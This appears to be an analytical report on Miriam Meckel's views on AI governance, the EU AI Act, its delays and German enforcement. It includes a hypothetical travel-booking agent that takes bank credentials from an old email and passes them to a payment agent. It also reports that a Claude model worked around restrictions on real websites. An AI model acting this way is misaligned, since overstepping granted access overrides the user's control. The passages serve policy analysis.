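# Miriam Meckel on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and Europe's dependence on US technology

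## Who Miriam Meckel is and how she sees AI

Miriam Meckel (born 1967) is a German professor of communication, journalist and entrepreneur who comments on artificial intelligence and how governments should handle it. Her remarks on policy are mostly about the worldwide limit she wants on decisions by machines, the EU AI Act, and Europe's reliance on US technology companies. The EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. European discussions of US technology often refer to digital sovereignty, which is the ability of a state or region to run and control the digital technology it depends on.

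### Career and outlets

Meckel came to AI from media and politics. SIAF's *Professor Miriam Meckel*, a short biography from a Zurich lecture organiser, lists studies in journalism and communication science, sinology, political science and law, in Münster and Taipei. She worked as a journalist and then as a professor in Münster, which she left in 2001 to join the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. She stayed there until 2005. Tech Europe's *Prof. Dr. Miriam Meckel*, a conference profile from 2025, lists her posts there as government spokesperson and then State Secretary for Europe, International Affairs and Media. A state secretary ranks just below a minister. She therefore had responsibility for European affairs, though only at the regional level, and left the post almost two decades before the EU had an AI law.

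Since 2005 she has taught at Switzerland's University of St. Gallen, where her professorship is in corporate communication. According to Digital X's speaker profile, *Prof. Dr. Miriam Meckel*, she moved into business journalism in 2014 as editor-in-chief of the weekly WirtschaftsWoche. She was its publisher from 2017 to 2019. By 2019 she was also building ada Learning, a company that trains other organisations' staff to work with AI.

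Meckel's fullest account of AI is *Alles überall auf einmal* ("Everything everywhere all at once"), a March 2024 book she wrote with Léa Steinacker for both beginners and people who know the field. Steinacker is a social scientist who did her doctorate at St. Gallen on the social effects of AI, and is one of Meckel's co-founders at ada. Meckel also writes a column for the business daily Handelsblatt, gives interviews and speaks at conferences. At the Tech Europe conference in May 2025, she spoke on "Humanity, AI and the Future of Europe".

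In late 2025 she added a podcast, "Meckel & Matthes", with Handelsblatt's editor-in-chief Sebastian Matthes. It appears every Friday, and iq digital's announcement, *New Handelsblatt podcast*, lists power shifts between states and corporations among the show's subjects. A sentence from the book is as much Steinacker's as Meckel's, and an opinion from the podcast may be Matthes's.

### Generative AI, language models and agents

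Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code on request. The text comes from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer text. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Meckel and Steinacker give the example of the sentence "I like drinking coffee with milk". If the internet contains it millions of times, the model calculates that "milk" very probably follows "I like drinking coffee with". In their account, the model estimates the next word well enough for people to find sense in the result, without understanding what coffee or milk is.

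They also tested ChatGPT with a calculation based on the size of GPT-3.5, the model behind its first version, which has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters (numbers set during training). They described an office tower with 96 floors and 100 people on each, who have to answer 175 billion questions at one minute per question, and asked how long the job would take. GPT-3.5 answered 0.0264 weeks, which is less than four and a half hours. GPT-4 answered just under 35 years, which is correct if everyone works around the clock. A later version of GPT-4 assumed eight-hour days and 250 working days a year and answered about 152 years.

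The example is meant to show that such models have no intuition or consistency, and calculate badly unless the training data happen to contain what they need. This is a fair description of early ChatGPT, but it soon became outdated as a description of language models in general. The example already shows improvement, since the third answer is correct and makes sensible assumptions that nobody had asked for.

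An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself to reach a goal that a user has set. ada, which teaches customers to build agents, gives the examples of preparing a report or sorting incoming requests. A person normally reads each of a chatbot's answers before anything happens, but an agent may have taken several steps before anyone looks, so where a human should check or decide becomes a practical question.

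### A technology that could go either way

The book takes its title from the film "Everything Everywhere All at Once", which Meckel and Steinacker watched on a flight to a festival in Texas. The film's heroine discovers that she has parallel lives in many universes, but the airline's entire summary was that a Chinese woman has trouble with her tax return. Meckel and Steinacker compare that summary to how people currently describe AI, which they see as accurate in a way but far short of what is going on.

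They see AI as a new general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and society as steam power did, and call the new systems "steam engines of the mind". From this they draw their central claim, that AI could bring relief from drudgery, prosperity and even evolutionary progress, or the decline of democracy, the loss of rights and dehumanisation. They think people can still influence which future comes about.

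The authors see both hopes and risks for politics. They wonder whether AI could make political systems more representative of what people believe and want. They imagine using generative AI to analyse the emotions and facts in a society's public debate and give an accurate picture of the public mood at any moment. They leave open whether this might help people talk to each other with more nuance or start a fight over who controls the signals the AI evaluates. Such a fight seems plausible, since a continuous measure of public opinion would be very useful to anyone who wants to steer it. More fundamentally, the authors worry about whether people will still be able to tell truth from forgery and rely on broad agreement about which is which.

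Their sharpest warning is that if understanding of AI stays with "a few elite circles", most people will be exposed to its risks and will no longer know who or what is deciding for them. Distraction, fake news and discrimination would follow, with disadvantaged groups shut out "under the fig leaf of statistics". Eventually, people would hand the freedom and autonomy to shape their own lives "to the machines and their operators".

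The warning covers both the machines and the operators who own and run them, so it is about power as well as technology. This matters for everything Meckel says about policy.

Their first remedy is education. The prologue invites readers onto the lower rungs of a climbing frame for thinking, where they can gain experience and so help shape what comes. This is sensible, but it only partly addresses the problem they describe. If an employer's software turns down a job applicant, knowing how a neural network works will not help her much unless she can also find out that software made the choice and has somebody to complain to. Both require rules and somebody to enforce them.

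The authors want "a few" rules to hold in the AI universe too. In the prologue, they write that human beings must remain a central part of how value is created and, above all, have the decisive say over their own future. The opening chapters go no further, and regulation gets its own chapter near the end, under a title that translates as "We hold the strings". The wording is much weaker by the end of the first chapter, where the question is how to ensure that people continue to *have a say* in when, how and where AI systems are used. A law based on the prologue's wording would reserve certain choices for humans, while one based on the later wording might require only a human somewhere in the process.

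Meckel's views on AI rest on the idea that it is a tool. The book's stated thesis is that AI must always support, strengthen and improve people, and the authors would have preferred a name like "machine usefulness" to "artificial intelligence". They cite Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician often called the first programmer, who insisted that a calculating machine only does what people order it to do. One lesson they draw from her is that humans set the rules and decide what a machine should and should not do. They then ask whether that is still true, and how people can avoid becoming "the tools of our tools".

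It is a good question to put to their own thesis. Lovelace's machine followed instructions written by a person, whereas a language model learns its behaviour from data, and an agent chooses some of its steps itself. The first chapter even describes a time when AI systems have long been cognitively superior to people. A tool can be better than its user at a particular job, but if it is better at thinking in general, calling it a tool states how people ought to treat it and does little to show that they will manage to. The thesis holds up as a demand, and it explains why Meckel cares so much about who decides.

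She is blunter in interviews. *Miriam Meckel* (Schlangenotto, 2024), a profile for a speakers' agency, quotes her telling the news magazine SPIEGEL that AI could help humanity reach a new level of civilisation, with higher productivity and knowledge spread around the globe. "All of this is possible if we follow certain rules," she said, though the quoted passage does not specify them. She described the alternative as a dystopia in which truth counts for nothing and anyone can falsify anything. The agency sells her talks and has good reason to show her at her most hopeful, but she describes herself as an optimist, and her condition that we follow rules matches the book.

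Meckel dismissed predictions that AI will soon end the world: "With respect, that's bullshit." She considered the alarm a marketing ploy by people like Elon Musk, who she believed wanted a pause in the development of language models so that he could continue developing his own undisturbed. She may be right about Musk, but his motives have no bearing on whether the risk is real. Her argument also fits badly with a case that she and Steinacker report themselves. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had no rival product to protect, left Google in May 2023 to warn of the dangers of the new models. Her remarks in SPIEGEL do show that she worries about falsified truth, lost autonomy and concentrated power, which AI could cause without turning on its makers.

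### ada Learning and the interest in AI skills

Meckel warns that too few people understand AI, and she has a commercial interest in being believed because she co-founded ada, a company that teaches people about it. According to ada's *Growth needs strong Roots*, she, Steinacker and the entrepreneur Verena Pausder founded the company in 2019 out of the Handelsblatt Media Group, the publisher of Handelsblatt and WirtschaftsWoche. Elsewhere ada dates its founding to 2018, as does the book. Meckel was chief executive when the book came out, and by May 2025 Tech Europe listed her as executive chairwoman. The Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *Merger Notification* (2021) records a plan by a company of the Signa group to acquire about a third of ada through a capital increase, which the authorities did not prohibit.

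In late 2026 the business's main products are ada Flow, a learning platform, and ada Shift, a twelve-week programme in which a company's employees build their own AI solution. Flow costs individuals €39 a month. Shift costs from €3,000 per person before tax, and ada asks for teams of at least five, so the smallest order is about €15,000. On its website ada claims more than 70 partner organisations and shows the logos of Audi, Allianz and the German federal government, among others. The federal research ministry has also funded the platform's development. Meckel therefore comments on what governments should do about AI while the German government is both a client of her company and a source of its funding.

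The link to regulation is even closer, because the AI Act creates demand for what ada sells. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has obliged companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures for the AI literacy of their staff, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI competently and recognise its risks. Three days before the duty took effect, an ada director gave a webinar on it, *KI-Kompetenz gemäß Art. 4 KI-VO* (Cipierre, 2025), in a series on implementing the Act. She explained the wording of the article and the knowledge employees would need, and closed with the address of ada's own course. ada advertised that course with a handbook for meeting the requirements of Article 4.

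It is hard to say how much the duty is worth to the company. The duty never forced anyone to buy a course. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, tells companies that they need no certificate, may train their people internally, and can find free courses. Legislators revised the duty in July 2026, and ada now tells customers that the focus is on supporting the development of AI literacy and that the law requires no specific level. The company still offers a learning path on the Act, but its main pitch is now agents and workflows, which firms want for reasons other than the law.

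Meckel has disclosed her business interest, at least in print. The author's note in her book introduces her as co-founder and chief executive of ada Learning. Disclosure doesn't settle whether the business influences her argument, and neither the note nor ada's product pages discuss this. Her interest is a reason to want independent evidence when she calls for more training or defends a legal duty to provide it, but not a reason to think she is wrong. People sometimes found schools because they are convinced a skill is scarce, and poor public understanding of AI is a problem whoever profits from the remedy. Her proposal for a worldwide limit on what machines may decide has no such obvious tie to ada's sales.

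## The limit she wants on decisions by machines

Meckel's most specific proposal for governing AI is that "AI must never decide what AI is permitted to decide about". She made it in *We must never humanise AI*, an interview for the Swiss retailer Migros, when Fischer De Santi asked which rule she would most want to enforce if she could help shape a global AI law. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in spring 2025, because she talks about an event from that February as current news. She didn't explain how the rule would work.

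### What the rule forbids

Suppose a bank lets software approve or refuse loans of up to €5,000 and leaves larger loans to its staff. Setting that limit is a different kind of decision from refusing a loan, because it determines which decisions the software makes at all. Under Meckel's rule, the software may keep deciding on small loans but may never raise its own limit to €50,000, even if its record is excellent and the higher limit would save the bank money.

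Meckel wants to deny machines what German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the authority to determine the extent of one's own authority. Germany's constitutional court has long insisted that the European Union lacks it. The EU has many powers, but only its member states can give it new ones. Meckel doesn't use the term in the interview, but her rule would put AI in a position similar to the EU's.

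There is a good reason to stop software from extending its own remit. A wrong decision about a loan harms one applicant, and the bank can correct it. If the software can also give itself new powers, it can change every other limit on it, and the people who should correct its mistakes may no longer have the authority to do so.

The rule is also very permissive. It would allow a machine to dismiss employees or set prison sentences, provided that people had given it the job. Yet it might forbid some harmless things. Many companies let software handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a person. The rule allows this if staff set the test, for example that every insurance claim above €1,000 goes to a human. But if the software learns from experience which claims count as hard, it is choosing, claim by claim, which ones to decide itself. Meckel's wording bans that, though she probably doesn't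 intend it to.

### The e-mail to US federal employees

Meckel's example of AI leading to "disenfranchisement and dehumanisation" comes from the United States. In her account, millions of civil servants received an e-mail from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body she describes as led by Elon Musk. They had to explain within hours why their jobs should continue to exist, and AI then evaluated who could stay. She called this undignified, and extremely dubious given the state of the technology.

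Her account is right about the scale, but it makes the e-mail sound harsher than it was. The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, sent it on Saturday, 22 February 2025, under the subject line "What did you do last week?" It asked employees to send about five bullet points on the past week's work, with a copy to their manager, by the end of Monday, a little over two days later. It didn't ask anyone to justify their job. The threat came from Musk, who wrote on X that he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation. By Monday the agency was telling departments that replies were voluntary.

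The part about AI is the least certain. NBC News reported on 24 February, citing three people with knowledge of the system, that officials expected to feed the replies into a language model to help determine which jobs were necessary. Musk described the exercise as a check on whether employees had a pulse and could answer an e-mail. Meckel presented it as fact that software decided who kept their job, but NBC's report is evidence only of a plan.

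Even if everything happened as she described it, her worldwide rule would not have prevented it. In her account, people around Musk decided that AI should judge the replies. The machine didn't choose its own task, so the rule would have allowed this. A different principle, which she mentions in the same answer, would have helped the employees. She says that many legal systems, including Switzerland's, provide for good reasons that "human beings must always have the final say". She needs this principle as well as the worldwide rule, which stops machines from taking authority but doesn't protect people when other people hand it over.

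### Legal rights to a human decision

The law does not give people the final say in every case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or ending a job would count. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person have a human step in, give their own view and contest the decision.

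Much depends on the word "solely". If a manager signs a list of dismissals that software drew up, a human has formally made the decision. European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that this isn't enough, and that the human needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, even if the lender's employee formally makes the final decision.

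Swiss law is weaker than Meckel's remark suggests. Under Article 21 of the Swiss data protection act, in force in its current form since September 2023, a company must inform people when a fully automated decision has legal consequences for them or affects them considerably. They may then state their position and ask for a human to review the decision. These duties do not apply if the person has expressly agreed to an automated decision, or if the decision concerns a contract and grants the person's request. A machine in Switzerland may therefore decide alone, and a human has the final say only if the affected person asks for a review.

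Article 14 of the EU AI Act is different again, because it regulates design. It covers only high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI used where errors can seriously harm people's safety or rights, such as AI that helps decide on dismissals. Providers must build such a system so that the people overseeing it in use can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest with systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

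The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them. Just before that date, Bergt (2026) reported in the newspaper taz, in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, that other parts of the Act would take effect while important ones had to wait. For now, an employee in the EU who loses her job because of an algorithm's decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR and employment law.

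### An agent books a trip

The laws protect people from decisions that others make about them. Meckel's rule would go further by also covering machines that act on a person's behalf. She told Fischer De Santi that AI agents would eventually carry out entire sequences of tasks on their own, such as booking trips. The access they need for this is already common. The *Digdeep Podcast* (2026) from MCML, a Munich research centre for machine learning, describes agents that work independently and have direct access to a user's e-mails, files and calendar.

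A user might ask such an agent to book three days in Lisbon for less than €800, and give it a prepaid card and access to her e-mail and calendar. The agent compares flights, chooses an early one and pays with the card. She might have preferred a later flight, but the choice was within the agent's task and Meckel's rule allows it.

Then the hotel asks for a deposit of €150 by bank transfer. The user never gave the agent access to her bank account, but the agent finds her login details in an old e-mail. It starts a second agent that specialises in payments and gives it the login details. The second agent transfers the money.

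The rule applies here because one AI has decided, without anyone asking the user, that another AI may make decisions about her money. That handover broke the rule before any money moved, even if the hotel is real, the deposit is correct and she is pleased with the result.

Small changes make the case much harder. The user may have ticked a box when she installed the agent that allowed it to "use other services as needed". A human being has then drawn the line, but without knowing that she was giving the agent access to her bank account. Or the agent may ask for permission, but it is the ninth request of the morning and she clicks "yes" without reading it. Both versions comply with Meckel's sentence, yet the user has little control over the outcome, and less than the company that wrote the text beside the box and designed the requests.

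It is also unclear what counts as deciding. The agent may have found the login details and passed them on as the next steps towards booking a hotel, without ever considering whether it was allowed to use them. If the rule covers only an agent's explicit decisions about what it is allowed to do, it will miss the most likely kind of breach.

A workable version of the limit would therefore restrict access rather than decisions. No agent would be allowed to use or pass on access that a person had not granted for that purpose, however it came to do so. Banks and software companies could check this, at least in part. EU payment law already requires banks to ask for two independent proofs of identity for most online payments, so the second agent would probably fail unless it also controlled the user's phone. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 clearly covers the example, because the agent isn't judging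 the user and holiday-booking software is not normally a high-risk system.

### Who would enforce it worldwide

Meckel wants a global rule, but there is no global legislature to pass it, and the main powers govern AI very differently. Euronews' *Gesetze, Versprechen oder eiserner Griff* (2026) sums up their approaches in its headline as laws (the EU), promises (the United States) and an iron grip (China). If the rule were binding in Europe but only a company promise in America, the protection of the user in the example would depend on where her agent comes from.

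Ruhdorfer (2026), in *Ist KI überhaupt regulierbar?*, a newsletter for the German magazine Krautreporter, asks whether decisions in Berlin or Brussels matter when the big AI companies are in the United States, and whether American decisions matter when China is also pushing ahead. She takes three discouraging examples from a book by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft. The medieval Church tried to ban the crossbow, an Ottoman sultan tried to keep out the printing press, and Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine to protect hand knitters. She concludes from them that nobody can ban a technology once it exists. But she writes in her subtitle that regulation worked for nuclear weapons.

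Meckel's rule would restrict less than any of those bans did. Companies could keep their models and nearly all their uses, which ought to make agreement easier. But compliance would be harder to check than with a nuclear treaty. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, whereas a software agent's permissions are settings inside a company's systems and can change thousands of times a day. Companies that complied would also be at a disadvantage, because an agent that stops and waits for a human is slower than a competitor's agent that takes what it needs without asking.

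The rule also doesn't specify which humans should draw the line. In the bank example, it could be the board, a regulator or a parliament. In the American case, it was a small group around the president, and Meckel objected to what they chose. Her book with Steinacker warns about the operators of machines as well as the machines themselves, so one might have expected her most important rule to mention the operators.

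### "Just a tool"

Directly after stating her rule, Meckel says that AI is very powerful technology but "also just a tool". But the rule makes sense only because an AI system, unlike a literal tool such as a hammer, can settle a question without any person having chosen the answer.

A better version of her point is about responsibility. In *Die digitale Welt wird besser und schlechter zugleich*, a conversation with the education researcher Leineweber, the legal scholar Ruschemeier argues that AI is not an independent actor but a system made up of technology and the people around it, which requires human oversight and responsibility. On this view, "the AI decided" is never a complete account of what happened, because people built the system, gave it access and chose not to check it. Meckel's rule then forbids those people to set up a system that can widen its own powers.

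This also explains her objection to humanising AI. She says the problem is that people use words like "lies" about AI at all. In her view, people have given language models whatever authority the models seem to have. Her warning is useful when someone mistakes a fluent answer for a reliable one, when an employer blames the software for a dismissal, or when people treat ChatGPT as their best friend. Meckel suspects these people like it because a machine is patient, always has time and doesn't judge, which she thinks shows how rushed human contact has become. She sees a real problem if AI replaces relationships.

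The comparison with a tool is less useful for agents. Meckel compares AI to the steam engine, which she says did not replace train drivers but gave them new possibilities. But a steam engine always had a driver, and companies want agents largely because they can run without one. In October 2026 the US company Anthropic reported, in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. A description of this behaviour need not credit the model with feelings or a will, but it has to include that the system, unlike a hammer, pursues a goal and finds ways past obstacles. Avoiding such language because it sounds too human makes it harder to see the danger that Meckel's own rule is about.

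Meckel herself doesn't avoid describing AI in human terms. In the same interview she calls AI her "sparring partner", describes language models as "masters of rhetoric" and talks about start-ups whose few employees each lead a team of agents. Such language is common in writing about agents and isn't a serious fault. Her use of it suggests that the useful distinction is between describing what a system does in human terms and believing that it is a person.

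Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above finishing a task, THE Journal reported in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (September 2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under this code the travel agent would have come back without a hotel and told the user why. That is close to what Meckel asks for, and it doesn't depend on calling AI a tool. But the code is Microsoft's own, so the company can change it. At the time, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and was planning a revised version to guide development from 2027.

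### Other rules for generative AI

Apart from the worldwide rule and the human final say, Meckel proposes little in her interviews that a legislator could write into law. When Fischer De Santi said that ChatGPT ignores copyright and asked whether it can create anything new, Meckel talked about creativity and did not ask for any change to copyright. She mentioned extreme cases in which AI tools had prompted people to leave their partners or take their own lives, but proposed neither liability for the companies nor special protection for minors.

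Labelling is the most surprising omission, because forged content is one of her main worries. Neither Meckel's warnings to SPIEGEL about falsified truth nor her answers to Migros include a call for labels. TU Darmstadt's *New Podcast Episode* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act's transparency rules, which apply from 2 August 2026, do require providers to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form, and that deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, sound or video) need a further notice. Germany's government welcomed the exceptions for art and the press. According to Bundesregierung's *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland*, no label is needed if an image, recording or video is obviously not genuine.

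She returned to the subject of manipulation in a Deutschlandfunk radio interview on 15 November 2026. The introduction to *Wie kluger KI-Einsatz Demokratien helfen könnte* (Balzer, 2026) summarises her view that people already use AI to manipulate, but that under "the right conditions" it could also strengthen citizens' ties to democracy by making democracy more accessible, direct and pragmatic. The introduction doesn't specify those conditions. She may have been more precise about labels, liability or children in her Handelsblatt columns or on her podcast, where she has more room than in an interview.

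## The EU AI Act and the dispute over innovation

When Meckel and Steinacker's book appeared in March 2024, the AI Act was almost law. The member states' representatives had approved a final text on 2 February. Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) noted that this ended fears that Germany, France and Italy might still block it. Parliament voted in favour on 13 March. Meckel and Steinacker therefore wrote their 22-page chapter on regulation during the negotiations or just after they ended.

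No assessment by Meckel of the AI Act, or of whether regulation slows innovation in Germany and Europe, has been found, so it isn't possible to tell whether her view has changed. Her Handelsblatt columns are the most likely place to find one. In the prologue, Meckel and Steinacker call the existing economic model outdated and dysfunctional in many places, and think AI could raise productivity if people use it properly. These views are compatible with either supporting or opposing the Act.

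Her podcast comes closer to the subject. Rephonic's listing for *Meckel & Matthes* describes an early 2026 episode about German pessimism and quotes a wish for less of the supply chain law and of a regulation on coolants. The listing doesn't show whether Meckel or Matthes said this, and neither rule is about AI.

### How the Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI into levels by the harm they could do. *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, a short summary from the Austrian arts institution Ars Electronica, gives examples for each level. The Act prohibits social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and then treating them worse for it. It sets strict duties for high-risk uses, for example in courts and healthcare. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act does not regulate most other software.

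Sorting AI systems by use works only if somebody knows what each system is for. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, because it can do many different tasks and end up in many products. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no separate rules for such models. Legislators added these rules after ChatGPT came out, and they apply to the model's maker regardless of what its customers build.

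Article 4 originally required companies to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that governments should merely encourage companies to train people. Legislators kept the duty on companies but dropped the required level. The Act never set a specific fine for ignoring Article 4, so the change may make little practical difference. There is no record of Meckel commenting on the change.

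### A hiring tool built on a US model

Suppose a firm in Leipzig with 30 employees and €4 million in annual sales makes a program that scores job applications from 0 to 100. It pays an American company for access to a language model and adds its own instructions. A haulage company in Hamburg buys the program to fill warehouse jobs.

The American company has had duties under the Act since August 2025, because it offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It must document the model, tell firms such as the one in Leipzig what the model can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. If the model is among the most powerful, the company must also test it for large-scale dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents. These duties do not require it to find out whether the model is fair to people who apply for warehouse jobs.

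That task falls to the Leipzig firm. Software that sorts job applicants is high-risk, and the firm is its provider because it sells the program under its own name for that purpose. The firm will have to manage the program's risks for as long as the program is on sale, check for bias, keep records, write instructions, make human oversight possible as Article 14 requires, and run a quality management system. It then assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector, and registers the program in an EU database. The haulage company has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge and tell applicants that it is using the software.

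This division makes checking for bias awkward. The Leipzig firm didn't train the model and can't see most of the data used to train it. It can submit 1,000 applications twice, once under the name Stefan and once under Mehmet, and compare the scores. If the applications under Mehmet score four points lower on average, the firm can remove names before the model scores applications, but a school in Ankara or fluent Turkish may still reveal the applicant's background. Only the American company can retrain the model, and when it releases a new version, the Leipzig firm has to repeat the test.

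For now the firm has few of these duties, because the high-risk rules for hiring don't apply until December 2027. The Act has banned analysing applicants' emotions in video interviews since February 2025, and data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. A version on the market before December 2027 stays exempt from the high-risk rules until the firm significantly changes its design. This gives the firm a reason to launch early, though few software products stay the same for long.

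The possible fines are also smaller than companies often hear. Friedrich, in *KI-MIG decided*, a consultancy's guide to Germany's implementing bill, warns of fines of up to €35 million, but that maximum is for banned practices. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for small firms the limit is the lower of the two. The Leipzig firm could therefore be fined at most €120,000, although the authorities could take its program off the market.

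### The postponement

The day after the Act entered into force, Basic Thinking (2024) commented that it would change nothing at first. Just over a year later, the Commission said it wanted to revise the law before most of it applied. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that political commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision. Organisations such as Access Now, which had worked hard to get the Act passed, feared losing what they had won. The Commission explained its decision by saying that the technical standards were late. These standards turn a general requirement, such as "accuracy", into something a company can test.

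Parliament adopted the revision, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. The main dates are now as follows.

| Part of the Act | Original start | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Same date, literacy duty softened |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Same date |
| Transparency, including marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Same date, but until 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |
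| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The revision has drawn criticism from people who want opposite things from the law. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Gstrein, in *The EU AI Act*, fears that the Commission's proposal threatens constitutional control of AI and thinks it lacks vision. The first complaint fits the Leipzig firm well, since it gets 16 more months but must still meet nearly all of its duties.

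### Enforcement in Germany

The Act applies in Germany without a German law, but each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce it. Germany missed the deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed, as Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains. The responsible ministry had a draft bill in September 2025. The cabinet approved the bill, known as KI-MIG, on 11 February 2026, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026), an entry in the official register of lobbying. The bill gives the Bundesnetzagentur the central role. It still had to pass parliament.

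At a Science Media Center briefing, the law professor Philipp Hacker pointed to a possible conflict between the German draft law and EU law. DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, supports the draft's aims but warns of fragmented responsibilities, missing contact points and unclear procedures. These problems could burden a small company as much as the Act itself, because it needs to know whom to ask about its obligations.

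The delay in Berlin makes little difference to the American company in the example, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself and has been able to fine their makers since August 2026. But the delay matters to an applicant in Hamburg, who needs a German authority with clear powers.

The dispute over how much to regulate continued on 25 September 2026, when the Bundestag debated AI regulation at the Greens' request. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) summarised the questions as whether German developers have enough freedom and what has become of the state's promise to protect people.

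### A hasty law or a necessary one

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, is one of its most prominent critics. He told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025 that "alarmism and time pressure" do not produce solid laws, as quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill*. Trending Topics' *AI Act Architect*, a technology podcast interview with Mazzini, quotes him in its title as calling the existing rules "way more than enough".

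The history of the rules on general-purpose models supports the complaint about haste. ChatGPT appeared a year and a half after the Act's first draft, and negotiators settled the new rules in a marathon session in December 2023. In GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, says, "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law." He also insists that the law was designed to evolve. Critics can add that the burden is uneven. A large American company spreads its legal costs over hundreds of millions of users, while the firm in Leipzig must recover its own from a few dozen customers.

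Yet haste doesn't explain the Act's biggest practical problem, which is that legislators have had to postpone the high-risk rules. Those rules were in the draft from the beginning, and legislators worked on them for almost three years, while the rules on general-purpose models were added late and took effect on time. The high-risk rules may be hard to write well, because the same text has to suit hiring software, border control and medical devices.

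Defenders answer that an imperfect law is better than none. In Science Media Center's *AI Act* (2023), a briefing held on 7 December 2023 during the negotiations, Hacker welcomed the emerging compromise on foundation models, an older term for roughly the same thing as general-purpose models. The compromise helps in the hiring example because, if the law regulated only the final product, the Leipzig firm would have to vouch for a model whose maker did not have to give it any information. If there were no high-risk rules either, a rejected applicant would have to show that a program she has never seen had discriminated against her.

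*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, a 2025 position paper, goes further and argues that thoughtful regulation is the foundation of innovation, citing aviation, medicines and welfare systems. It presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and become clear only once it is hard to change. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good example of this later stage. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The harm went on for years before the government resigned over it in 2021.

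The comparison with aviation and medicines shows that innovation can survive strict rules, but not that the AI Act's benefits outweigh its burdens. People do fly more readily because they trust the safety rules, but drug approval is slow and expensive, and favours large companies that can afford it.

The Commission's members make a more commercial argument. In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for internal affairs and migration, rejects the claim that EU technology rules stifle innovation. Europe hopes to attract investors with rules that are stable and the same in every member state. One law is certainly easier to follow than 27, but the promise of stability was less convincing in April 2026, when the EU was changing the AI Act's application dates.

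Meckel shares concerns with both sides. She insists that humans have the final say, which fits the purpose of the Act's high-risk rules, but she also hopes for a productivity boom that critics think the Act endangers.

### What the Act costs

Opponents of European regulation most often point to how little Europe invests in AI. iwd (2024), the news service of an employer-funded economic institute in Cologne, puts private AI investment between 2013 and 2022 at almost $249 billion in the United States and $7 billion in Germany. Adjusted for the size of the two economies, the American figure is still more than five times as high. But the Act wasn't in force in any of those years and hadn't been proposed for most of them, so it didn't create the gap, though it may widen it. Earlier EU laws such as the GDPR could have contributed, as could Europe's smaller supply of venture capital, but the totals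 don't show how much each contributed.

The evidence that companies find the rules confusing is better. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a white paper based on interviews, found that small and medium-sized companies often struggle to work out which rules apply to them and how to show that they comply with several laws at once. The problem is worst where the Act overlaps with older rules on medical devices, machinery and finance. Companies have an interest in describing rules as burdensome, and interviews can't measure how many products they abandoned because of the rules. But Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the legal texts in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for a European Parliament committee. They judged each law well targeted on its own but found that together the laws create "significant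 regulatory complexity".

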